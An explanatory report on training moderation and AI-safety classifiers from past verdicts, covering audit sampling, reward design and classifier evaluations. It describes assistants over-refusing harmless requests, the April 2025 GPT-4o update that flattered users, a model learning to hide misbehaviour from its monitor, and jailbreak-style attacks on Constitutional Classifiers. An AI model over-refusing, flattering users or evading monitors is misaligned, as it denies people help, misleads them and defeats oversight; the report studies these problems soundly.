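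Dropping old labels requires no record of why they became outdated. In the earlier example, a six-month age limit would remove the old verdicts in six months, whereas waiting for new labels to outnumber them took 20 months. But a rare kind of violation with ten confirmed examples a month would be left with only 60 examples. Age limits can also widen the gap in errors between groups, as they did in the bank fraud simulation.

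### Models that read the written policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so the platform has to retrain it when the rule changes. A language model can instead take both the policy and the post as input. In principle, the platform only has to edit the policy.

CoPE is a small model that the moderation company Zentropi built for this purpose. Its developers trained it on policies that contradict one another, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a single definition of hate speech. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it is at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm.

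Other tests show that a model can be given a policy and still not apply it. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models four sets of rules for different settings. For example, the rules allowed an ordinary insult in esports stream chat but banned it in shopping reviews. Models often failed to change their judgements when the rules changed, especially when a rule allowed something that conflicted with their safety training. That is a problem for changes like Meta's, which made the rules more permissive.

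In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge the same texts under separate criteria, including harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it shows intent but contains no instructions, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 marked it as violating both criteria.

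On conversations with chatbots, the four models tested matched the original, general labels 90% to 94% of the time. When the two criteria, intent and instructions, called for different answers, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. One weakness is that the correct answers came from another language model's ratings, although the majority of five people agreed with those ratings on 84% of a sample for intent and 98% for instructions. Newer models may do better.

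### Instructions compared with examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared two ways of telling a model a platform's rules. The test set, ModerationBench, has 4,000 Bluesky posts that the researchers labelled by hand. Models received either Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long, or label descriptions with ten examples of posts that Bluesky had given each label, plus ten safe posts.

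The table shows results for the random sample of posts in the test set. F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. Gemma is a Google model that anyone can download.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
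| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The scores are based on very few violations. The recall figures are all consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts, of which Gemini found 16 with either kind of guidance. If so, its two F1 scores differ because of a single extra false alarm. Bluesky's recall of 0.12 means it caught three of the 24 posts, whereas the audit by Singh and colleagues found that it caught six of 27. Bluesky's F1 would be 0.36 on the audit's figures, so Gemini's lead is real but probably smaller than the table suggests.

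The difference in speed and cost is clearer. Examples made Gemma more than six times slower, because it had to process many extra images with every post. They also multiplied the cost of labelling the test set by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6. With detailed instructions, models flagged roughly half the share of posts that they flagged with label descriptions alone.

Choosing the examples most similar to each new post worked worse than choosing typical ones, because it made models flag too many posts. A likely reason is that all the similar examples had a Bluesky label, so the model was given no similar posts that had been left unlabelled.

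### What these models inherit from past verdicts

Examples taken from a platform's records contain its old decisions, which directly influence new ones. After a rule change, someone has to check these examples as they would training labels, although there are far fewer examples to check.

Earlier training is harder to undo. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general model it was based on scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one set of safety labels apparently made the model worse at following another. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and also did worse than its general counterpart.

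The written policy may also leave out guidance that reviewers use every day. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers filled part of the gap with rules from Hive, the company whose software labels images for Bluesky. A platform might fill such gaps with past verdicts, or use those verdicts to decide which wording of the policy works best. Either choice would reintroduce old standards.

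Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes. A platform could test this by running a model with the old and new policies on two groups of posts, one affected by the change and one not. The model's decisions should change for the first group and stay the same for the second. Reviewers would have to label both groups under the new policy, since stored verdicts on the first group reflect the old one.

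## Using safety verdicts to train AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants collect verdicts on conversations, much as platforms collect them on posts. A company can use these verdicts to train the safety classifier that monitors the assistant, or to train the assistant itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish terms that allow parts of both uses, but they disclose little about how verdicts are used to train the assistant.

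### What the companies say about flagged conversations

Anthropic lets people who use its Claude assistant for personal use choose whether their chats train its models, but that choice doesn't apply to chats flagged for safety. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use flagged chats to improve how it detects violations and enforces its policies, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", such as safety classifiers.

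Anthropic's privacy policy is broader. Under the version in force since July 2026, which ConductAtlas compares with the previous one, Anthropic will use flagged chats for "model improvement" even if the user has opted out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. An older version of the policy mentioned detection and enforcement but not research. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported that the company could use flagged chats to improve abuse detection, but not its models. Safety research could include training an experimental assistant on flagged chats. Anthropic does not say whether it trains the Claude models it releases on these chats.

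According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI describes no special rule for flagged chats, so it may train on them on the same terms. Its privacy policy (OpenAI, 2026) lists preventing misuse as a separate reason for using personal data. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) covers automated detection, human review and appeals, but not whether the resulting verdicts become training labels, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

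Google gives the clearest account of safety verdicts being used to improve an assistant. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that reviewers read some consumer chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better replies to help Google's models improve. The notice also lists "updating safety classifiers" among Google's uses of chats. It does not explain how Google picks chats for review, so it is unclear whether most of them were flagged.

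| | Flagged consumer chats and safety classifiers | Flagged consumer chats and the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May train its safety team's models on them, even after an opt-out | Allows "model improvement", but doesn't say whether released Claude models learn from them |
| OpenAI | Doesn't say | May train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, with no separate rule for flagged ones |
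| Google | Uses chats to update classifiers | Uses reviewers' corrections of harmful replies, but doesn't say how many come from flagged chats |

Business customers get stronger protection. OpenAI does not train on their content by default. Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts when a classifier detects suspicious activity, but promises not to train any model on those logs. For developers who use Gemini in their own software, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how employees "confirm or correct" the automatic classification. Google rules out training on the logged data, although these corrections would make useful training labels.

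These promises protect customers' secrets, but they leave a gap in the training data. Hospitals and security firms often use business products, and their legitimate questions about poisons or software flaws can look like violations. A classifier trained only on consumer chats may have few examples of these harmless questions to learn from.

Sometimes the company has a verdict but no conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for customers who don't let the company keep their prompts. Software checks their conversations, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected violation. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI gets *y* without *x*, which is not enough to train a classifier. Customers can share a conversation to appeal, but those who do will mostly think the flag was wrong, so the shared cases would be unrepresentative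 too.

A verdict can also outlast the conversation it was based on. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Once Anthropic deletes a chat, nobody can reread it under a new version of the rules.

### From a flag to a classifier

If someone asks Claude how to get past a building's alarm system, a classifier scores the exchange as it happens. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If the score is high, the system may block the reply or send the conversation to review, where a person or another model records a verdict. The company can then use the conversation and its verdict to train the next classifier.

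So far this resembles the path of a Facebook post, but far fewer people see a private chat. Someone who asked for dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to report the reply. User reports therefore reveal little of what the classifier missed, and its own scores largely determine which conversations get a verdict.

### From a verdict to a reward

To train the assistant, the company has to turn a verdict into a *reward*, a number that tells the training software how good a reply was. A typical process has four steps:

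1. Reviewers judge a set of the assistant's replies.
2. A separate model learns to predict those judgements. (The company can also use an existing safety classifier.)
3. The assistant writes several replies to each of many prompts, and the separate model scores them.
4. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A simple reward combines helpfulness and safety:

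reward = *h* − λ*s*.

Here *h* is a score for helpfulness, *s* is the classifier's score for a violation, and λ is the weight given to safety. Suppose λ is 2 and a nurse asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. A full answer has *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, for a reward of 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. A refusal has *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.01, for a reward of 0.18, so training favours the answer. If the classifier has learned from mistaken verdicts to score such answers at 0.6, the reward for answering falls to −0.3 and training favours the refusal. The assistant may then refuse even if no enforcement system would have blocked the answer.

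OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two versions of this process. In one, GPT-4 graded replies against a written rubric, and its grades became part of the reward. The assistant earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. In the other, OpenAI collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as untrue, rather than as violations of a usage rule, and used them to help train its reward models.

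Anthropic is less specific. It says that Claude learns to protect users through its constitution (a written set of principles), human feedback and "prompt classifiers", and that Anthropic uses feedback from Claude's behaviour after release to improve safety. Enforcement classifiers could therefore supply part of the reward, or they could help in some other way. None of the three companies has clearly described putting its routine enforcement verdicts directly into an assistant's reward.

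### How the new assistant changes the classifier's data

Training the assistant changes the replies that the next classifier will learn from, whereas training a classifier doesn't directly change what users ask or what the assistant replies.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 violating replies a week, 800 of a familiar kind and 200 of a hidden kind. The classifier catches 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the hidden ones. The company trains the assistant to avoid the flagged replies, and each kind becomes rarer in proportion to how often the classifier caught it.

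| | Familiar kind | Hidden kind | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations before training | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged before training | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Violations after training | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Flagged after training | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The assistant now produces 74% fewer violations, but the classifier's recall has fallen from 74% to 35%. The classifier itself has not changed. Its recall fell because most of the remaining violations are of the kind it seldom recognises.

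The effect on the next classifier is mixed. The hidden kind now makes up 20% of the flagged violations, up from 3%, which could help a new classifier learn it. But the company collects only 90 confirmed violations a week, down from 740. If it discards old labels, the next classifier may get worse at detecting the familiar kind, which could matter when someone finds a way to make the assistant produce it again.

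Refusals create a different gap, because when the assistant refuses the nurse's question, it never writes the careful answer that a reviewer might have approved. This is closer to the bail example than to an unflagged post, since there is no answer to inspect. Unlike a court, though, a company can test the option it didn't choose. It can have a version of the assistant write the answer and ask a reviewer to judge it, without sending it to a user.

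### How OpenAI chose conversations to label in 2022

In August 2022, OpenAI released a free moderation service for developers and announced it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built the classifier behind the service. Annotators labelled text specifically to train the classifier. But the text came partly from real use of OpenAI's products, and the existing version of the classifier helped choose which text they labelled.

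The difficulty was that violations were rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about one in 5,900. OpenAI therefore started with a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with its latest classifier. It then picked items for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that some of the data still resembled ordinary traffic;
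- at random from items that scored above a threshold, to find likely violations;
- from items that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

This selection found up to 22 times as many violations as random sampling. If the full gain applied to hateful threats, 10,000 labelled prompts would contain about 37 of them instead of two. The random part was still essential because it was the only one of the three that could find violations the classifier had confidently scored low.

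OpenAI also weighted each group of similar items in the mix by the square root of its size, so that large groups didn't crowd out small ones. A group of 10,000 items, for example, would get 10 times the weight of a group of 100, rather than 100 times.

Some of the quality checks could miss certain labeling errors. For each category, auditors reviewed ten items that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. This could show whether annotators had overlooked violations that the classifier scored highly, but not violations that both had missed. In another check, the engineers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and looked for labels that differed from the predictions of the model trained on the other half. This method finds isolated mistakes, but if annotators make the same mistake throughout the data, both models learn it and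 their predictions match the wrong labels.

Early versions of the classifier made errors such as confidently labelling the words "black women." as hateful. The engineers responded with 69,000 artificial examples that put the same negative phrases next to groups of people and next to objects such as a "black blanket". The comparison helped the classifier learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself. The average score for hateful content, which summarises precision and recall across thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

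OpenAI has since replaced that classifier. It told EU regulators that a version released in September 2024, which handles images as well as text, scored 42% better on an internal test using the same kind of measure. The gains were largest in languages other than English. The company did not say how it chose the new training data. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* confirms that an internal version of the moderation service still checks ChatGPT prompts and replies.

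OpenAI now also uses models that reason about a written policy before deciding, which reduces the need for labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on complicated risks, so labels are still needed.

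### Training on examples written from a policy

A company can avoid many of the problems of flagged data by having a language model write the training examples. Markov and colleagues did this for rare categories and had people label the results, which noticeably improved the classifier. But the classifier got worse when they added twice as much unchecked artificial text as they had labelled data.

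Anthropic later trained classifiers mainly on artificial examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of what users may and may not ask for in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. A language model used the list to write thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and replies. It then translated and reworded them, and imitated the tricks people use to get around safety rules. Anthropic used these examples to train one classifier to check what users write and another to check Claude's replies.

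In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%. An earlier version had also resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), greatly reduced both costs. A very cheap first check reads signals from inside Claude as it works, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that considers the question and reply together. The system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests and adds about 1% to computing costs. In a million requests, that is 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the first system. (The two studies define the rate slightly differently.)

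These rates show that a company can build a useful classifier from artificial examples, without waiting for an older classifier to flag real ones. The company can also cover a new danger before anyone has asked about it. But the rates apply to a few narrow subjects, so they don't show that artificial examples would work as well for harassment or hate speech, where context matters more.

The classifier can still miss a kind of harm if the written list leaves it out or if the language model's examples misrepresent how people ask about it. Engineers also need real traffic to measure false refusals, since artificial users may be clearer and more polite than real ones. In the newer system, the larger classifier can't catch an attack that the first check lets through.

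### Why assistants refuse harmless requests

An assistant *over-refuses* when it turns down a request that the rules allow. Training on flagged cases makes this likely because those cases are an unusual set of examples.

Suppose 100,000 conversations contain the word "kill". Most are about games, novels or frozen computer programs, and 500 are violations. A classifier flags 400 of the violations and 267 harmless conversations. Violations make up 60% of the flagged set but 0.5% of all conversations. An assistant trained mainly on the flagged set may learn to refuse most requests containing "kill", including requests for help killing a frozen program.

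Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested part of this explanation in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained open language models on data containing different numbers of safety examples, which showed how to respond to unsafe requests. A few hundred examples, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is good evidence that an unbalanced set of examples can cause over-refusal.

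In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that training an assistant on human safety judgements made it too cautious. They compared it with an assistant whose reward came partly from a language model applying detailed written rules about when to help and when to refuse. On a combined score for avoiding both unsafe replies and needless refusals, the assistant trained on human judgements got 91.7 out of 100 and the one trained with rules got 97.1.

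Training labels are only one cause of needless refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) consists of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Much of Llama 2's caution came from its standard opening instructions, which urged it to be safe. When the researchers removed them, its refusal rate fell to 14%.

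Over-refusal is also avoidable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reported that both models refused well under 1% of harmless test requests, despite extensive safety training. Anthropic's test prompts were less misleading than those in *XSTest*, so the two tests' results aren't directly comparable.

All the training experiments used purpose-made labels, and nobody outside the companies has shown that enforcement labels caused a particular assistant to over-refuse. It is still reasonable to infer that they can, because flagged data tend to lack the harmless examples resembling harmful ones that helped in these experiments. A company that adds enough of these examples may not have the problem.

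### The April 2025 sycophancy incident

Feedback from users can quickly change an assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become *sycophantic*. It flattered them, agreed with poor ideas and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so an assistant trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

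The problem got past several tests. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the favourable results. The trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because, much like the new reward, it relied on whether users liked the replies.

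Unlike enforcement verdicts, the ratings recorded whether users liked a reply, not whether it broke a rule. Reviewers have no obvious reason to reward flattery. The incident is evidence that rewards based on live use can change an assistant in ways its developers don't expect, but it doesn't show that safety verdicts would cause the same change. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

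### When the training target is also the test

A safety classifier can measure how often an assistant breaks the rules if the classifier's mistakes stay roughly constant. Training the assistant on the classifier's verdicts makes that less likely.

In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 740 of the assistant's 1,000 violations. A company that had measured this 74% recall could estimate the total by dividing the number of flagged violations by 0.74. After the assistant has learned from the flags, the classifier finds 90 violations, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 122, but the true number is 260. The company would report an 88% reduction in violations when the actual reduction was 74%.

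The assistant in this example did improve, but the estimate is wrong because training removed the violations the classifier could detect much faster than the ones it missed. This happened without anyone trying to cheat. More training could widen the gap between the estimate and the true violation rate. Researchers have also found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to hide misbehaviour from it instead of stopping.

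Replacing the classifier with a new one helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. If the assistant and the new classifier learn from the same verdicts, they may learn the same mistake, and their agreement will look like good behaviour by the assistant. Anthropic's use of Claude models to check Claude raises a similar concern, although fine-tuning and different instructions can make the checker behave quite differently from the assistant.

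The company can keep using verdicts as rewards, but it also needs some human judgements that never enter the training of either model. These must come from people who don't see the classifier's score, and they must cover conversations that the classifier didn't choose. The company also has to limit how often engineers consult the results, because repeatedly adjusting the assistant until it passes amounts to training it on those judgements.

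## Sampling and training methods that correct the labels

A platform can get judgements that don't depend on its classifier by taking a *random audit sample*. It randomly draws items from all its traffic, with known probabilities, and people review every one regardless of its classifier score. The sample measures what the flags miss and can supply those missed violations as training examples. The drawback is that most of the sampled items are harmless.

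### What a random audit sample measures

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen posts and find *k* violations. The estimated prevalence is *k*/*n*. If the true prevalence is *p*, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If flags had already caught *c* of the *k* violations, the estimated recall is *c*/*k*. For a true recall of *r*, its standard error is

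√(*r*(1 − *r*) / *k*).

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The precision of the recall estimate depends on how many violations reviewers find, so when violations are rare, reviewers must read many posts to get a precise estimate.

| Prevalence | Reviews to find 100 violations, on average | Reviewer-days at 500 posts a day | 95% interval for prevalence |
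|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.8–1.2% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 200 | 0.08–0.12% |

With 100 violations, an estimated recall of 50% has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many reviews. A sample of the size in the table will contain fewer than 100 violations about half the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least 100, the platform needs about 17% more reviews.

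Reviewers' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.1%. They recognise 90 of the 100 violations, but also wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless posts, which is about 500. The measured prevalence is 0.59%, almost six times the true figure. Experts can correct most of this error by rechecking the 590 posts marked as violations, which takes little more than a day. Finding the ten missed violations is much harder, because they are among more than 99,000 posts marked harmless. The platform can estimate the miss rate with less work by mixing some known violations into the posts reviewers check.

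### Reviewing more of the likely violations

A platform can find more violations with the same number of reviews by *stratified sampling*, which means dividing posts into bands by score and sampling each band at a different rate. The table applies this to the invented platform with a million posts and 2,000 violations, 1,090 of them never flagged. The platform doesn't know the numbers in the "Violations" column.

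| Score band | Posts | Violations | Posts reviewed | Violations found, on average | Posts each review represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 910 | 500 | 455 | 2 |
| Middle | 19,000 | 760 | 2,500 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Low | 980,000 | 330 | 7,000 | 2.4 | 140 |

The platform estimates the total by multiplying the violations found in each band by the number in the last column and adding the results. The estimate averages 2,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,550 to 2,450. A simple random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 violations and give an interval of roughly 1,100 to 2,900.

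The estimate for the low band is still uncertain. Reviewers have a 9% chance of finding no violations there, in which case the platform would estimate that the band contains none. Each violation they do find adds 140 to the estimated total. Moving more reviews to the higher bands would produce more training examples but make the low-band estimate even less certain.

### Inverse-probability weighting

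The last column of the table contains the inverse-probability weights introduced earlier. If π<sub>*i*</sub> is item *i*'s chance of entering the sample, the estimated number of violations is

Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the sum covers the reviewed items and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In training, engineers multiply each item's loss by its weight, 1/π<sub>*i*</sub>. An item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review has a weight of 1,000, so it stands for itself and 999 similar items that nobody reviewed.

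The estimate is right on average, but large weights make individual estimates unreliable. Suppose 100,000 low-scoring posts contain 500 violations, and the platform decides independently at random whether to review each post.

| Chance of review | Reviews | Weight | Standard error of the estimate of 500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 67 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 222 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 707 |

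At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the reviewers find no violations and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1,000. One mistaken verdict would raise or lower it by 1,000.

Effective sample size measures this loss. It equals (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is each item's weight. A training set with 1,000 flagged posts of weight 1 and 100 low-scoring posts of weight 1,000 has an effective size of about 102. The flagged posts still help the model recognise the violations they contain, but they add almost nothing to an estimate for all traffic.

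Engineers sometimes cap the weights to reduce this instability. With a cap of 100, the low-scoring posts above would count for a tenth of their true number. The model would vary less between training runs, but the flagged posts' share of the total weight would rise from about 1% to 9%, so the training data would no longer match the platform's traffic.

The weights must also match each item's real chance of review. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, the "doubly robust" method that failed used the model's score as the chance of observing a label. The real chance was 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. A platform can avoid guessing these chances by selecting items for review with a random number generator and recording each item's chance of selection at the time.

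### Exploring uncertain kinds of post

An audit sample draws cases for review from across all traffic or across fixed bands. *Exploration* means choosing some cases for what the model could learn from their labels, even if reviewing other cases would prevent more harm today.

Without exploration, feedback can be one-sided. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives the example of a spam filter whose users never check the mail it marks as spam, so the filter gets no correction when it hides a good message. According to the paper, one-sided feedback can cripple standard learning methods that update a model only after a mistake.

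Lykouris and Weng study exploration in "learning to defer", where a model decides some cases itself and passes others to human reviewers, whose time is limited. The system must decide what to do with each post immediately, whether to send it to review, and which waiting post reviewers should see next.

A common way to explore is *optimism*, which means treating each uncertain option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If the option is poor, trying it produces data that correct the estimate. In moderation, the system sends a post to review when the largest plausible benefit of reviewing it outweighs the delay to other posts.

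Lykouris and Weng prove that optimism can fail with only two kinds of post. The system starts with an accurate estimate that half of text posts are harmful, but it has no information about videos, 95% of which are harmful. People view a text post for 96 times as long as a video, so reviewing a text post prevents more harm. Reviewers take each post from the longer queue, which is always the text queue. They almost certainly never review a video, so the system has no evidence against videos and keeps them all online. Optimism fails here because it counts only the benefit of reviewing the current post, not the value of its label for decisions about later posts.

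Their algorithm adds a second queue for posts whose labels would be most informative:

1. For each kind of post, the system calculates a range that very probably contains its average harm. A positive average means that the system should remove unreviewed posts of that kind, and a negative one means that it should keep them.
2. If the range extends far enough on both sides of zero, the system cannot yet tell which decision is better.
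3. When such a post arrives and the label-driven queue is empty, the post enters that queue.
4. Reviewers judge it before any post in the ordinary queue. The label-driven queue never holds more than one post, which limits the delay to other work.

In a simulation with 100,000 time steps and about 38,000 videos, the system that relied on optimism reviewed none. The new algorithm soon learned that videos were usually harmful. The paper's formula for the range implies that about 85 reviewed videos would be enough to determine whether this was true.

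The formula can also waste reviewing effort. The text posts in this simulation have an average harm of exactly zero, so removing them all is no better or worse than keeping them all. Yet with the settings used, they would keep qualifying for priority until they had received more than a million reviews. A platform could choose a wider margin around zero and accept some uncertainty about kinds of post for which the decision matters little.

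The guarantees assume that reviewers make no errors and that the harm of each kind of post doesn't change over time. If reviewers consistently misread a dialect, more reviews would make the system more confident in the wrong answer. If scammers start using cooking videos after the system has classified them as harmless, the label-driven queue may stop sending them to review. A small random audit of every kind of post would still catch some of the scams.

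### Hotmail's daily question

*Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) describes a "Feedback Loop" of more than 100,000 users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Every day, Hotmail randomly chose one message addressed to each of these users and asked them whether it was good or spam. Users gave tens of thousands of answers a day, and the researchers analysed more than two million from April to June 2003.

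Hulten and colleagues preferred this to spam reports because it produced many examples of good mail and didn't depend on which messages annoyed people enough for them to report. They had heard that the more offensive spam was, the more likely users were to report it, which would leave less offensive spam under-represented.

*Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) explains that the users received a special copy of the chosen message, even if the original was already in the junk folder or deleted. This let Hotmail learn about messages its filter had hidden without turning the filter off. Recipients could also judge things that an outside reviewer couldn't, such as whether they had signed up for a newsletter.

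Yih and colleagues estimated very roughly that 3% of the labels were still wrong, including some phishing messages that users had marked as good. Users also disagreed about identical messages, and the share who called a message spam could be 20%, 50% or 80%. Some had perhaps asked for the message and others hadn't, so disagreement didn't always mean that a label was wrong.

The sample was not perfectly representative either. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* reports that Microsoft contacted members and enrolled those who agreed. Judging by the number of daily answers, many requests also went unanswered. Choosing one message per person also gives mail to busy accounts a smaller chance of selection. A message has a 1 in 5 chance if its recipient gets five that day, but a 1 in 100 chance if the recipient gets 100. Weighting these messages by 5 and 100 would correct for this difference,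 but not for differences between people who answer and people who don't.

### Letting blocked payments through

An email can be labeled from a copy, but some decisions prevent the outcome that would become the label. If a company blocks a card payment, the cardholder can't later dispute it as fraud. The payments company Stripe has dealt with this by letting through a small share of the payments its fraud model would have blocked.

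Suppose a company's model would block 10,000 payments a week. The company releases a random 1% of them, and 80 of the 100 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. The model's estimated precision is 80%, with a standard error of four percentage points. The company can therefore estimate that the model would block about 2,000 honest payments a week, which it could not have learned from the blocked payments. If the average fraudulent payment is $50, releasing the sample costs $4,000 a week.

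The company could lower the cost by releasing 5% of the payments just above the threshold, each with a weight of 20, but only 0.1% of the most suspicious ones, each with a weight of 1,000. It should also make the random choice once per card or account, rather than once per payment. If each payment had its own 1% chance of release, a fraudster who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

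### When releasing a violation is unacceptable

Letting suspected violations through is easiest to justify when the harm is small, reversible and falls on the company that gains the information. A payments company can refund a cardholder, but a social network can't undo a threat once its target, who never agreed to take part in an experiment, has read it. Facebook's holdouts, which delay action against some accounts to measure precision, raise the same problem.

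Child sexual abuse material, credible threats of violence and working instructions for weapons capable of mass harm should never be released for sampling. The possible harm is severe, and in some cases publishing the material is a crime. Private intimate images are also a poor choice, because a few views can cause a victim lasting harm. For spam or mild insults, a brief release to a small audience might be defensible, especially if a reviewer checks each item soon afterwards.

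However, platforms seldom need to publish content to learn whether it breaks a rule. A reviewer can judge a removed post while it stays hidden, as Hotmail's users judged copies of mail in the junk folder. Letting content or accounts through is useful mainly when the correct label depends on later behaviour, such as whether a new account starts to send scams. Even then, the company can sometimes restrict the account while watching it, although the restriction may change the behaviour the company wants to observe.

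### Training for the worst plausible labels

A platform that can't explore enough can at least avoid treating missing labels as known. Valdrighi and colleagues start with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the chance that each unexamined item is a violation. If nothing is known about an item, the limits are 0 and 1.

Let loss₀ be the model's loss if the item is harmless, loss₁ its loss if the item is a violation, and *d* the difference, loss₁ − loss₀. For an unexamined item, training uses

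loss₀ + log(e^(*ld*) + e^(*ud*)).

If the limits are correct, this loss is at least as large as the item's true expected loss, so reducing it guards against the worst labels the item could plausibly have. In effect, the model learns from a fractional label between *l* and *u* that leans towards whichever end gives its current score the higher loss. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.4, a model that could output any score for the item would give it 0.27, whereas labelling the item benign would push the score towards zero.

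The method can be applied to the earlier example, in which 10% of violations are a familiar kind, 90% are a hidden kind, and one number controls both scores. The table assumes no information about the hidden kind.

| Training data | Score of familiar kind | Score of hidden kind | Loss on all posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged posts only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| Flagged posts and worst-case loss | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
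| All posts, with labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The worst-case loss prevents nearly all the damage from training on flagged posts. But the hidden kind of violation still scores just below the review threshold of 0.5, so reviewers don't see it. The method makes the model less confident about unexamined posts but doesn't identify which of them are violations.

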